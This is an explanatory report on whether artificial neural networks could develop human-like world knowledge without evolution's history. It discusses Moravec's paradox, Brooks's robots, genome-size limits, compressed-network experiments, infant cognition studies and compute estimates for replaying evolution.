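# Could a neural network develop human-like world knowledge without evolution's millions of years of embodied experience?

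## What is the argument, and what does it claim?

World knowledge is what a person knows about how objects, space, bodies and other agents behave, most of it never put into words. Everyone who has it has a brain with a very long evolutionary history. Some researchers conclude that an artificial neural network, which has no such history, cannot develop comparable knowledge on its own. Others think that a network can get it from humans, learn it from less experience than people suppose, or make up for the missing time by running fast.

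Handing someone a full cup of tea takes a good deal of world knowledge, which few people could recite as a list of rules. The giver holds the cup level, moves it more slowly than an empty one, turns the handle towards the other person, and lets go only on feeling them take the weight. Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI*, consider what a robot would need to know, beyond the words, when told "pass me the cup, but be careful as it is fragile": where the cup is and whether it is within reach, that objects go on existing, how to grip without breaking, what the speaker wants, and how people will feel if the cup breaks. Tan and Jaiswal (2023), in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, ask whether a glass cup will break when someone drops it. The answer depends on gravity, the kind of glass and what it lands on (a bed,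 say), and most people answer without noticing that they have made assumptions about these.

The person giving the cup can be described as having a world model, an internal model that represents the state of the surroundings and predicts how it will change, including in response to actions. Pezzulo and colleagues reduce this to latent states, which are facts about the surroundings that cannot be sensed directly, and a transition model, P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of the next state s′ given the present state s and an action a. If s is a nearly full cup and a is a quick tilt, most of the probability falls on states in which tea has spilled on the floor.

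Embodied experience comes from sensing and acting through a body in the physical world. A toddler gets it by tipping cups over, but a program does not get it by processing a million sentences about cups.

### What a neural network is, and how it learns

An artificial neural network consists of many simple units that loosely imitate nerve cells. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each one by a weight (the strength of that connection), adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the sum. The weights hold almost everything the network has learned. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador calculates that a network of N units, all connected to one another, has N thresholds and N² weights, so a network of 1,000 units has 1,001,000 adjustable numbers. His paper, *A critique of pure learning* (2019), is one of the main modern statements of the case for evolution.

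Training sets those numbers, which usually start out random. The program runs an example through the network and measures how far the output lies from the target, as a single number called the loss, L. Calculus then gives, for every weight w, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and the program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

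Here η is the step size. After many repetitions, the network does well on its training examples and, if training has gone well, on new examples too.

In supervised learning, people provide the targets as labels, such as the word "giraffe" attached to a photograph. Labelling gets expensive. Zador mentions one system for answering questions about images that needed more than ten million labelled examples. Self-supervised learning doesn't need people to label the data, because it hides part of the data and trains the network to predict it. The hidden part might be the rest of a sentence beginning "the cup slid off the table and", or the last second of a video clip. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a network learns this way from a large amount of text, images or video. Later, shorter stages may use reinforcement learning, where the network acts and a reward signal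 scores the result.

The hope behind pre-training is that a network must acquire world knowledge to predict text well. A network that reliably continues the sentence about the cup might have learned something about falling and breaking, or it might have learned only which words tend to follow which. Much of the dispute is about how to tell these possibilities apart, and whether the difference still matters once the predictions are good enough.

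### The argument in premises

The argument against the network can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

1. Human world knowledge rests on what evolution built over millions of years of embodied life.
2. A neural network starts without it.
3. The network cannot acquire it from the data and the time that it has.
4. So a neural network cannot develop human-like world knowledge on its own.

Almost nobody disputes the weak reading of premise 1, that evolution left us with something useful. But the conclusion follows only if this inheritance is indispensable, so that no other route leads to the same knowledge. The inheritance is innate structure, meaning whatever the genome fixes before learning starts, which may be wiring, learning rules, drives or specific knowledge. Zador gives innate structure a very large role, arguing that the genome encodes most animal behaviour even though it is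 far too small to list the brain's connections one by one. Yet he presents this as a path towards networks that learn quickly, not as a reason to think that networks must fail. So one can accept a fairly strong form of premise 1 and still reject the conclusion.

The argument therefore depends mostly on premise 3, which makes two claims, one about data and one about time. The reply from speed disputes the claim about time. Artificial units run much faster than nerve cells, so a network could go through experience equivalent to evolution's in a short time. This reply assumes that the network can get experience that quickly. A real cup takes about four tenths of a second to fall from a table, however fast the network watching it computes.

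"Human-like" also needs a standard. Tan and Jaiswal set a high one for general intelligence by requiring a robot to cope with live, uncontrolled interactions over an extended period. They say this partly reflects what would convince other researchers, since no agreed test exists. Under a lower standard, the network's predictions about unfamiliar situations would only have to agree with people's. A network could meet the lower standard and fail the higher one, and some of the disagreement over premise 3 arises because people have different standards in mind.

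### Moravec and Brooks

The argument has two classic sources, both by roboticists. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) observed that computers could fairly easily reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests, but that engineers found it difficult or impossible to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. This is now known as Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, arguing that the sensory and motor parts of the brain hold "a billion years of experience about the nature of the world", while deliberate reasoning is a thin layer on top, perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing and walking feel easier to us than reasoning because our ancestors had far longer to get good at them.

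Moravec did not think that machines would stay behind. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* he recalled that *Mind Children* had scheduled humanlike performance for personal computers costing ten thousand dollars, in forty years, which would be 2028. Moravec (1991), in *The Universal Robot*, expected a thousandfold increase in computer power within a decade to make reptile-like senses and movement possible. So the author of the best-known passage in favour of premise 1 rejected the conclusion, and did so largely because he expected computers to become powerful enough. (A claim about power is not yet the reply from speed, which also needs the experience.)

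The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan points out in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, January 2026) that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A test would need a fair sample of tasks, but researchers discuss only the interesting ones. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as judging how bright an image is or playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices or reading undeciphered scripts. If researchers leave those out, then among the remaining tasks, what is easy for people will naturally be hard for machines. Narayanan also notes that the reasoning systems Moravec praised were symbolic programs from the 1970s, like STRIPS, which used rules written by people to work out how to stack blocks. Computer vision was a standard example of the paradox until deep learning sharply improved object recognition around 2012.

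I think the vision example is the strongest evidence against the argument, because networks learned the skill by training on data, with no evolutionary history of seeing. The example has limits, since naming the object in a photograph is very different from what a one-year-old does in a kitchen. But Narayanan's guess about where Moravec went wrong lends some support to premise 1. He suggests that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn without the older animal foundations. If he is right, a network that lacks those foundations has more to make up for.

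The second source is *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) by Rodney Brooks, who built mobile robots at MIT. Brooks considered how long different stages of evolution took, and he gives the following dates.

| Event | Years ago, according to Brooks |
|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion |
| Photosynthetic plants | about 2.5 billion |
| First fish and vertebrates | 550 million |
| Insects | 450 million |
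| Reptiles | 370 million |
| Mammals | 250 million |
| First primates | 120 million |
| Immediate predecessors of the great apes | 18 million |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million |
| Agriculture | 19,000 |
| Writing | under 5,000 |

On these figures, humans have existed for less than a thousandth of the history of life, and writing for a small fraction of that time. Brooks inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available", and that moving about and sensing in a changing environment is the hard part. He saw that someone could instead conclude from the same timeline that symbols might be the key invention, since development sped up once they arrived, and that AI could start there. He answered that robots based on symbols performed worse than his own.

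Those robots make it awkward to cite Brooks in support of the argument. One of them, Allen, treated each sonar echo as a repulsive force that weakened with the square of the distance, and moved in the direction of the summed forces. It avoided people who walked up to it. It had a body but almost no world model (Brooks held that "the world is its own best model"), and it had no evolutionary past, since engineers had designed its layers of behaviour by hand. Brooks was defending grounding, the connection between a symbol or internal state and the thing in the world that it is about. His target was symbolic AI, and he says in a footnote that the paper has nothing to do with neural networks. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, replied that there is a limit to how far a creature can go without concepts, and Allen's abilities do seem much closer to an earwig's than to a person's.

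### How many years?

The phrase "millions of years" covers very different spans. Macmillan's *Evolution of Brains and of Behavior*, a textbook section, dates the first brain cells to about 700 million years ago, and the review *The Deep Evolutionary Roots of the Nervous System* dates the first neurons to over 600 million years ago. The fossil evidence is more recent. Cosmos' *Fossil shows evolution of early nervous system* reports 535-million-year-old worm-like animals from China with a preserved nerve cord. The human line separated from that of chimpanzees roughly 6 to 7 million years ago, and Zador dates modern humans to only a few hundred thousand years ago, much more recent than Brooks's figure.

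So the period that belongs to humans alone is about one per cent of the time that nervous systems have existed. Which period matters depends on the kind of knowledge. Many animals benefit from knowing that a solid object will not pass through a table, and evolution may have been shaping this knowledge for hundreds of millions of years. People's ability to understand a request to be careful with a cup probably owes more to the last few million years and to culture.

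### Three meanings of "on its own"

People who disagree about the conclusion are often answering different questions, because "on its own" can mean without innate structure, without human text, or without a body.

Strictly speaking, nothing learns without innate structure. Zador cites the No-Free-Lunch theorem, by which every learning method does badly on some kind of data, so any learner must have restrictions on what it can learn. Engineers supply some of these restrictions when they choose a network's layout and learning rule. The narrower claim worth debating is that a network could develop human-like world knowledge from random initial weights, with no built-in knowledge of objects, space or bodies.

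A network that learns without human text has to learn from images, sound or sensor readings. This matters because people with evolved brains and bodies wrote the text, so a network that learns from it that cups break has inherited a result of embodied life without living one. Whether that should count against the network is partly a matter of judgment, since children also learn from what their parents tell them. Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024), in *Position: A Call for Embodied AI*, maintain that only agents that live in the world and interact with it can reach true understanding. Yet they would use language models as a foundation for such agents, and they compare this to the priors that newborns have, which gives pre-training part of evolution's role. Pezzulo and colleagues object to this order because human language builds on world models already formed through action, whereas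 most current robot systems start from language and add the rest later. Tan and Jaiswal doubt that text contains enough information. They argue that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat eventually depends on someone having eaten bananas of that shade.

The third meaning, without a body, depends on what counts as a body. Tan and Jaiswal allow sensing and acting in a virtual environment, and Paolo and colleagues would include a router that senses and manages network traffic. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, Oren Etzioni proposed operating systems and databases as real environments in which a software agent could act, and denied that AI research needs robots. None of these provides embodied experience as this report uses the term, because that requires the physical world. But an agent that can act and observe the results still differs from one that only receives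 data.

The answer can depend on which meaning is intended. A language model that starts from random weights has no body and no built-in knowledge of objects, but it relies entirely on text. A robot that learns from its own cameras and motors has a body but can do without text. A yes is hardest to defend for a network that starts from random weights and learns from raw video alone, although even then people have chosen where to point the camera.

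## What did evolution put into the human brain?

Natural selection does not pass on experience. A zebra that escapes a lion by turning sharply may learn something, but her foals inherit her genes, not the lesson, and those genes are the same whether or not she learned anything. Her escape affects evolution by letting her live long enough to breed. Apart from what parents teach their young, the events of millions of years could influence us only by affecting which DNA survived. The brain can therefore contain only as much of Moravec's billion years of experience as fits in a genome, which is small.

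### How much fits in a genome

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, or 2 bits, so the genome can hold at most 3.1 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, or about 775 megabytes. Zador rounds this up to a gigabyte and compares it to about an hour of streaming video. The true content is probably much lower. *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) points out that much of the sequence is to some degree random, and the same DNA also has to specify the liver and the immune system.

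A list of the brain's connections would be far longer than the genome. Suppose the brain's 86 billion neurons have 10¹⁴ synapses, the contacts through which one neuron affects another. Identifying each synapse's target neuron takes log₂(8.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 36 bits, so the list needs about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits, or 450 terabytes. That is roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even without the strength of each connection. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck, because the wiring has to pass through the genome in compressed form.

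A small animal's genome can be large enough to list every connection in its nervous system, but the human genome is not. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, wired in largely the same way in every individual of an inbred strain. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate that a complete table of which worm neurons connect to which would take about 90,000 bits, while the worm's genome can hold about 200 million.

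A short rule can specify a great deal of wiring, so the sum doesn't show that a human brain starts out blank. The rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" produces a grid of any size. Another example, from Zador, is the instruction to find the network that plays Go best, given the rules of the game. That instruction is also short, but finding the network takes far more work than stating it. The genome's wiring rules could resemble either example, or something in between, and the sum alone doesn't show how much knowledge of the world they contain.

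### Zador's case for innate behaviour

Zador's main evidence is how much young animals can do soon after birth. A squirrel jumps from tree to tree within months, a colt walks within hours, and a spider is born ready to hunt. He doubts that even a very clever learning method could learn so much from so little experience, so he credits the genome with most of these abilities.

He also explains why selection would favour this by comparing two species. One performs at 98 per cent of its adult level at birth, while the other starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to learn the rest. If their adults are equally good, the first outcompetes the second because more of its young survive and its generations are shorter. Learning is an advantage when it produces better adults, as it can where surroundings change within a lifetime. A fruit-eating animal might inherit a tendency to look for trees, but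 it has to learn where the local fruit grows.

An ability that appears early might still have been learned quickly, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change what the young animal experiences. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ in length and complexity. Pups raised by foster mothers of a different species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. They therefore didn't learn the difference from the foster mother's example, and it probably comes from the genome.

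Most of Zador's clearest examples of innate behaviour are specific responses to things that mattered to the animal's ancestors, such as burrowing, a rat's fear of fox urine, and a mouse's defensive reaction to a looming shape overhead. He says that humans are an outlier and spend more time learning than perhaps any other animal. It can therefore be true both that most animal behaviour is innate, as it surely is in insects, and that people learn most of what they know about cups and kitchens.

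His account of how innate and learned abilities combine is more relevant to humans. Rodents have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular spot and together form a map of its surroundings. Rat pups form such a map the first time they explore an open space outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps appears to be innate. The maps themselves are learned, since the cells form a new one in every new environment. Similarly, monkeys that have never seen a face prefer faces when they first see them, but each monkey has to learn the faces of the individuals it knows.

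These examples include both innate content and innate machinery, and the argument about neural networks depends on the difference. Innate content is a built-in fact or response, such as the fear of fox urine. Innate machinery is whatever makes an animal good at learning, such as a circuit ready to make maps, a rule for changing synapses, or a preference that keeps a young animal looking at useful things. Someone who says that a network "lacks what evolution gave us" could mean either. A network already has some machinery, in its layout and learning rule, but its designers usually give it no innate content.

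### Compressing a network into a genome

Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues tested whether a large network's abilities can be encoded in a much smaller genome. They used a large network that does the task, like a brain, and a much smaller one that acts as its genome by generating the large network's weights. Every unit in the large network has a binary label. The small network takes the labels of two units and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Labels can be short even when the network is big (10 digits are enough to tell 800 units apart), so a small genome can, in principle, generate a very large network.

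The procedure repeats three steps:

1. Train the large network on its task for a short time.
2. Train the small network to reproduce the large network's new weights as closely as it can.
3. Give the large network the weights that the small one generates, and return to step 1.

After 500 rounds, the researchers generated the large network from its genome and tested it before further training. It had to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and sort small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories, such as cats and airplanes. Guessing scores 10 per cent on each task.

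| Task | Compression | Correct before training | Correct after full training, without a genome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Photographs | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

In the first row, 1,973 numbers generate the 636,010 numbers in a network. At four bytes each, the 1,973 take up about 8 kilobytes. It is rather surprising that so little code can produce a network that reads digits "at birth", and this weakens the argument that the brain must start out blank because the genome is small. The method also worked for two video games. In one, BeamRider, a network compressed roughly 3,500-fold played almost perfectly from the start.

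Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. The digit network's genome didn't help with pictures of clothing, and the network learned slightly more slowly than one starting from random weights, as if it first had to unlearn the digits. But when Shuvaev and colleagues retrained the photograph network to read house numbers, it learned as fast as a network that had started with all the uncompressed weights, although its genome was 92 times smaller. When they transferred only part of the network, general features helped it learn the new task and specific ones hindered it. With just the first layer, which responds to simple features of an image, the compressed version reached 50 per cent correct in about 3.2 passes through the data, against 4.8 for the uncompressed one. Transferring only the last two layers, which respond to more specific features, made learning slower than starting from scratch.

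Compression sometimes also removed poor strategies. In a simulation of a running cheetah, ordinary training often produced odd ways of moving forward, such as sliding on its back. Networks generated from a genome, here only 4.9 times smaller than the network, made the cheetah run in the conventional way. When the researchers raised gravity by half, these networks did badly at first but adapted much faster than uncompressed ones, which had to abandon their odd ways of moving.

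In the photograph task, the genome raised the network's starting performance but did not make it learn faster. From there, the network followed the same learning curve as a random network that had reached that level. In the terms used above, the genome supplied content but not better machinery. This may simply be because the procedure rewards performance before training.

The method differs from biology in two larger ways. It compresses a network by a factor of a few hundred, which is far easier than the factor of 600,000 calculated for the brain, although nobody thinks the genome has to reproduce every synapse of an adult. Step 2 also copies learned weights back into the genome, so parents pass on what they have learned, which is called Lamarckian inheritance. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is biologically unrealistic, though they think its net effect resembles Darwinian evolution.

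### Evolving the ability to learn

Midler and Vazquez (2026) removed that Lamarckian step in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, a reviewed preprint in the journal eLife. Each network inherits starting weights, trains for a while and is then tested. The best performers become parents, but their offspring receive the weights the parents had *before* training, with some random noise added. What a parent learned therefore affects only whether it has offspring. Selection favours starting weights that help a network learn well, whether or not it performs well before training.

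The first task was to balance a pole on a moving cart for up to 1,000 time steps. Ordinary training and an ordinary genetic algorithm (selection on performance, with no learning during a network's life) both produced networks that reached the maximum. After 2,000 generations of the combined method, the networks kept the pole up for an average of 5.3 steps, no better than an untrained network's 6.9. But across 10,000 possible situations, their pushes had almost the same distribution as those of the genetic algorithm's successful networks, and a very different one from the untrained network's, so they weren't behaving at random.

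In the second task, networks learned facts about living things, for example that a canary can grow, move, fly and sing. After 4,000 generations, the evolved networks still did badly before their training was complete, but they needed only 148 passes through the data to master the task, against 1,597 for networks without the evolutionary history. Ordinary networks also learn to separate plants from animals first and then birds from fish, while the evolved ones learned the distinctions at every level at once.

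Midler and Vazquez's networks began with a low score but learned about ten times faster. Shuvaev and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with networks that began with a high score but learned no faster. The most likely reason is that Shuvaev and colleagues selected for performance at birth, while Midler and Vazquez selected for performance after learning. Natural selection acts on both, because an animal has to survive its first day and also grow up competent.

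The second result is less secure, and eLife's editors call the evidence "incomplete". One reviewer asked for a comparison with networks that alternate between brief training and added noise, without selection, to show how much selection contributed. The other reviewer thought the method was a rediscovery of existing ones and suggested that evolution had only made the network's internal responses to all the items very different from one another. That would make this one set of facts easier to learn without making the network a better learner in general. The networks evolved and trained on the same task, so the experiment can't rule this out.

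Gaining this speed also took 400,000 passes of training along any line of descent, 100 in each of the 4,000 generations, to save about 1,450 at the end. And the offspring inherited every weight, so there was no bottleneck. Biological evolution has had to work with both a bottleneck and Darwinian inheritance, while Shuvaev and colleagues included only the first and Midler and Vazquez only the second.

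### How fast selection can add information

The amount of information a genome can hold doesn't tell us how much natural selection has put there. The physicist David MacKay estimated how fast selection could add information to a genome in *Rate of information acquisition by a species subject to natural selection* (1999). Worden disputes the result in *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (2022) but explains the model clearly.

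In MacKay's model, a genome has G bits, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is its number of good bits. The population doubles each generation, and then the fitter half survives to breed. If each offspring is a mutated copy of one parent, the population gains up to roughly 1 bit per generation. This fits the intuition that selecting half of the candidates provides as much information as the answer to one yes-or-no question.

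Sex changes the result a great deal. If the bits start out random, the number of good ones varies between individuals like the number of heads in G coin tosses, with a standard deviation of √G/2. Keeping the better half of this bell curve raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or about 0.4√G bits. Mating then shuffles the survivors' good bits into new combinations, which restores much of the variation, so selection can make a similar gain in the next generation. A population without sex has to wait for new mutations to restore the variation, because each offspring is a copy of one parent.

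Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago, or 240,000 generations at 25 years each. At 1 bit per generation, selection could have added 240,000 bits since then. That is 30 kilobytes, about as much as 5,000 words of plain text.

For sexual reproduction, Worden assumes that the human genome contains on the order of 10⁸ bits of information, which gives √G = 10,000 bits per generation and 2.4 × 10⁹ bits, or 300 megabytes, in total. That is 24 times what such a genome can hold. With the full 6.2 × 10⁹ bits, the bound is about 2.4 gigabytes, still three times the size of the genome. With sex, MacKay's bound therefore allows selection to fill the whole genome well within 6 million years, so time is no longer the limit.

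The differences between the two species give a tighter limit. The chimpanzee genome published in 2005 has about 35 million single-letter differences from ours. If half of them arose on the human side and natural selection favored every one, they would amount to a little over 4 megabytes at 2 bits each, leaving out insertions and deletions. Most of them probably made little or no difference to survival, so the real figure should be much lower.

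Worden thinks that even the one-bit rate is too high for the brain. He sets the limit at log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the average number of offspring per pair. If a pair has 16 young and 2 survive to breed, as in the online essay *Natural Selection’s Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, the limit is 3 bits, shared among all the organs. He objects to MacKay that good bits do not simply add up. A chain of chemical reactions fails if one enzyme fails, and an eye or a brain needs many parts to fit together, so fitness is more like a product than a sum. In his example, a new trait needs 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 per cent. Evolving it in ten steps takes about 1,300 generations, a rate of 0.03 bits per generation.

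Worden is right that brains need parts that fit together, but he probably goes too far in dismissing the additive model as irrelevant to any species. Many traits depend on large numbers of genes with small effects, and Hledík and colleagues show that selection accumulates information most efficiently when it acts weakly on each position in the genome. They also prove a more general bound, in which the most information a population can gain per generation depends on its size and on how much fitness varies within it. A fixed limit of one bit per generation is therefore too simple to be a law, though it can serve as a cautious estimate.

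The totals are larger over longer periods, but still small by the standards of computer storage. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, estimated that our ancestors accumulated about 10⁸ bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period, which is 12.5 megabytes for the whole organism. Worden assumes about 100 million generations in that time, with a tenth of a bit per generation going to the nervous system. This gives an approximate upper limit of 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes, on the design of any animal brain. He puts the part that distinguishes humans from other primates at a few per cent at most, and thinks our brains differ mainly in having more circuits of the same kinds.

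If these estimates are roughly right, premise 1 has to rely on the older periods, because the last few million years were probably too short to add much new brain design. Even a small inheritance could still be important. The digit reader fitted into 8 kilobytes, and a few well-chosen bits can decide whether an animal learns anything at all. The estimates also don't measure how much searching it took to find those bits.

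### What newborns show

A newborn foal stands and walks within hours, and a zebra foal is soon running with the herd. This is hard to explain by learning, because the foal has moved its legs in the womb but has never had to carry its own weight. So at least some mammals are born with working knowledge of how their bodies and the ground behave. Human babies take about a year to walk, and most of the evidence about what they know comes from what they look at.

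The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke argues that humans too start with some knowledge of the world. In *Core knowledge* (2007), she and Katherine Kinzler propose separate inborn systems for objects, the actions of agents, number and space, and perhaps a fifth for social partners. The object system leads people to expect that things hold together as they move, travel along unbroken paths, and affect one another only by touching. These expectations make up much of intuitive physics, the everyday understanding that objects persist, stay whole, fall and push one another.

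Baillargeon, Spelke and Wasserman tested one of them in *Object permanence in five-month-old infants* (1985). A baby sat in front of a screen hinged to the floor of a small stage. The screen swung from lying flat towards the baby to lying flat on the far side and back, again and again, until the baby lost interest. Then the experimenters placed a box behind the screen, where the baby could see it until the rising screen hid it.

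In one test, the screen stopped when it reached the hidden box. In the other, the experimenters had secretly moved the box out of the way, and the screen continued through its full half-circle. The babies looked longer at the full swing, even though they had already grown tired of that movement. If they had cared only about new movements, they should have looked longer at the shortened swing. The researchers concluded that five-month-olds expect a hidden box to go on existing and to block a solid screen. Baillargeon (1987) later found the same pattern in some infants aged three and a half months.

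Critics doubted that looking times can support such a rich conclusion. In *Who put the cog in infant cognition?* (1998), Marshall Haith argued that researchers were reading adult-like reasoning into effects that simpler perceptual processes might explain. For instance, babies might look longer at the full swing because it contains more movement, which they like. Baillargeon had partly anticipated this objection in her 1987 study, where babies who saw the two swings with no box behind the screen looked at them about equally. The box therefore probably mattered to the babies, but they may not have reasoned about it as an adult would.

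### The empiricist reply

Even if the experiment measures what its designers intended, it doesn't show that the expectation is innate. A five-month-old who is awake for ten hours a day has had about 1,500 hours to watch objects disappear behind other objects and come back. Empiricists, who hold that such knowledge comes mainly from experience, can accept every result in the core knowledge literature and attribute it to fast learning.

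Seeing a partly hidden object as whole is one of the simplest parts of knowing about objects, yet babies seem to lack this ability at birth and have it a few months later. Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving back and forth behind a block that hid its middle. Afterwards the babies looked longer at two short pieces of rod than at one whole rod, which suggests that they had taken the hidden rod to be whole and found the pieces new. When Slater and colleagues (1990) tried this with newborns, the newborns looked longer at the whole rod, as if they had seen only two separate pieces.

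The absence of an ability at birth doesn't settle whether it is learned. Some innate traits, such as teeth, appear late, and a newborn's eyesight may be too poor for the task. To separate learning from maturing, researchers would have to control what an infant sees from birth, which they can do with newly hatched chicks but not with babies. They can also train neural networks on video from infants' head cameras to see how much can be learned from it.

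In *Rethinking Innateness* (1996), Elman, Bates and colleagues used neural networks to state the empiricist position more exactly. They distinguished innate representations, which are particular patterns of connection strengths that amount to knowledge, from innate architecture and innate timing. They accepted innate architecture and timing but doubted that the human cortex contains many innate representations, partly because the genome is too small to specify them.

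Experiments with compressed networks have weakened that last argument. If about 2,000 numbers can generate a network that recognizes digits, a small genome does not rule out innate representations, provided the knowledge is regular enough to compress. The principle that objects persist seems a good candidate because, unlike the layout of one's own kitchen, it is simple and holds everywhere.

Current evidence clearly shows innate content in animals, and human infants may well have some, but the case for innate machinery in humans is stronger. Machinery makes efficient use of a small genome because one good learning rule can serve a whole lifetime. Zador notes that the visual and auditory parts of the cortex are wired quite similarly, as one would expect if both largely followed a general design. Machinery is also the part of the inheritance that engineers can most easily imitate. Convolutional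 networks, which helped transform computer vision, have a layout partly inspired by the visual cortex. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, so a network that has learned to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. People built into the design the fact that the same feature can appear anywhere in an image, so the network did not need millions of years to acquire it.

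## Does the time evolution took show how hard the task is?

Moravec and Brooks both used evolutionary time as a measure of difficulty and concluded that seeing and moving are harder than reasoning. The same history also supports a more hopeful argument, which Moravec made himself. Evolution produced human intelligence without a plan, so engineers who are aiming for it should be able to produce it too, and probably faster. He compared intelligence to flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible long before people built aircraft.

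In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) split the hopeful argument into two versions. In the cautious version, evolution's success shows that the problem isn't extremely difficult, and engineers may use any method to solve it. In the literal version, engineers rerun evolution on a fast enough computer. The literal version matters to anyone who thinks a network needs evolution's millions of years, because it lets us estimate how much computation those years would require.

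### What it would cost to replay evolution

An evolutionary algorithm produces many variants, tests each one and breeds from the best. Testing usually takes the most computation, and to test a brain the computer probably has to run it. Shulman and Bostrom therefore count neurons instead of animals. They start with 10¹⁹ insects alive at any one time and assume each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly. This is deliberately high, since most small insects may have only a few thousand. The insects then have 10²⁴ neurons in total, which Shulman and Bostrom multiply by ten to include birds, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, giving 10²⁵. People hardly affect the total, since before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ of them, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons altogether.

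The next input is the number of floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications) needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks the cell's electrical currents realistically, takes 1.2 million, and models that treat the parts of a cell separately take a thousand to ten thousand times as many as that. A model that lumps neurons together could take only a hundredth to a thousandth as many operations as the simple one, or as few as one per neuron per second.

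Finally, the computer has to get through a billion years of evolution in one year, so it must run 10⁹ times faster than life did. The speed required is the product of the three numbers:

operations per second = neurons × operations per neuron per second × speed-up

- Cheapest model: 10²⁵ × 1 × 10⁹ = 10³⁴
- Simple neuron: 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷
- Most detailed model: 10²⁵ × 10¹⁰ × 10⁹ = 10⁴⁴

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The upper end is right, but their inputs give 10³⁴ for the lower end, a thousand times more than they state. A lower end of 10³¹ would require simulating each neuron with a thousandth of an operation per second, and every model they list needs more than that.

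The correction strengthens Shulman and Bostrom's conclusion that a century of growth in computing power would not be enough. The fastest supercomputer of the time, Japan's K computer, managed 10¹⁶ operations per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. A century at that rate multiplies power by about 10¹⁵, which would bring a machine like K almost exactly to the original requirement of 10³¹ operations per second. It would still fall short of the corrected requirement, 10³⁴, by a factor of a thousand.

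Ajeya Cotra reached a similar figure by counting different animals. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) predicts when someone could afford to train an AI system with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra compared the computation needed for training with several biological quantities, which she called anchors. The evolution anchor is all the computation nervous systems have done since the first neurons. According to a 2022 summary by Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, she assumes that the average creature computed about as much as a nematode, a tiny worm, and that about 10²¹ such creatures were alive at any time. Her median estimate is about 10⁴¹ operations.

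Cotra's figure is a total, while Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed that the computer must sustain for a year. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so 10³⁴ operations per second comes to 3 × 10⁴¹ operations. After the correction, the two estimates are within a factor of about three. This is partly a coincidence, because they make different assumptions about neurons. Shulman and Bostrom's least demanding case has 10²⁵ neurons, mostly in insects, each doing one operation per second. Cotra's worms also do about 10²⁵ operations per second in total, but with fewer neurons that each do more.

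For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that training PaLM, a language model Google built in 2022, took 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives about 10²³ for GPT-3 in 2020 and reports that the computation available for training has since grown about 3.6-fold a year. At that rate, the largest training runs of 2026 would use about 4 × 10²⁶ operations, though this is an extrapolation from PaLM, not a published figure for any model.

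| Computation | Operations in total |
|---|---|
| Training GPT-3 | 10²³ |
| One human brain from birth to age 32, at 10¹⁵ per second | 10²⁴ |
| Training PaLM | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Largest training runs of 2026, extrapolated from PaLM | about 4 × 10²⁶ |
| All nervous systems since the first neurons, according to Cotra | 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's replay, lower end as recalculated | 3 × 10⁴¹ |
| Shulman and Bostrom's replay, upper end | 3 × 10⁵¹ |

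(The Astral Codex Ten post gives Cotra's evolution anchor as 10⁴⁵, but Epoch AI's figure of 10⁴¹ is the one that fits her inputs.)

So the largest training runs probably fall short of a replay of evolution by a factor of at least 10¹⁴. Yet they use several hundred times as much computation as a human brain does while growing up, by Cotra's central estimate. Whether networks have had enough computation therefore depends on whether we compare their training with evolution or with a childhood. Cotra puts little weight on either comparison, 10 per cent on evolution and 5 per cent on a lifetime. She also raises the lifetime figure to about 10²⁸, partly because engineered things tend to be less efficient than natural ones.

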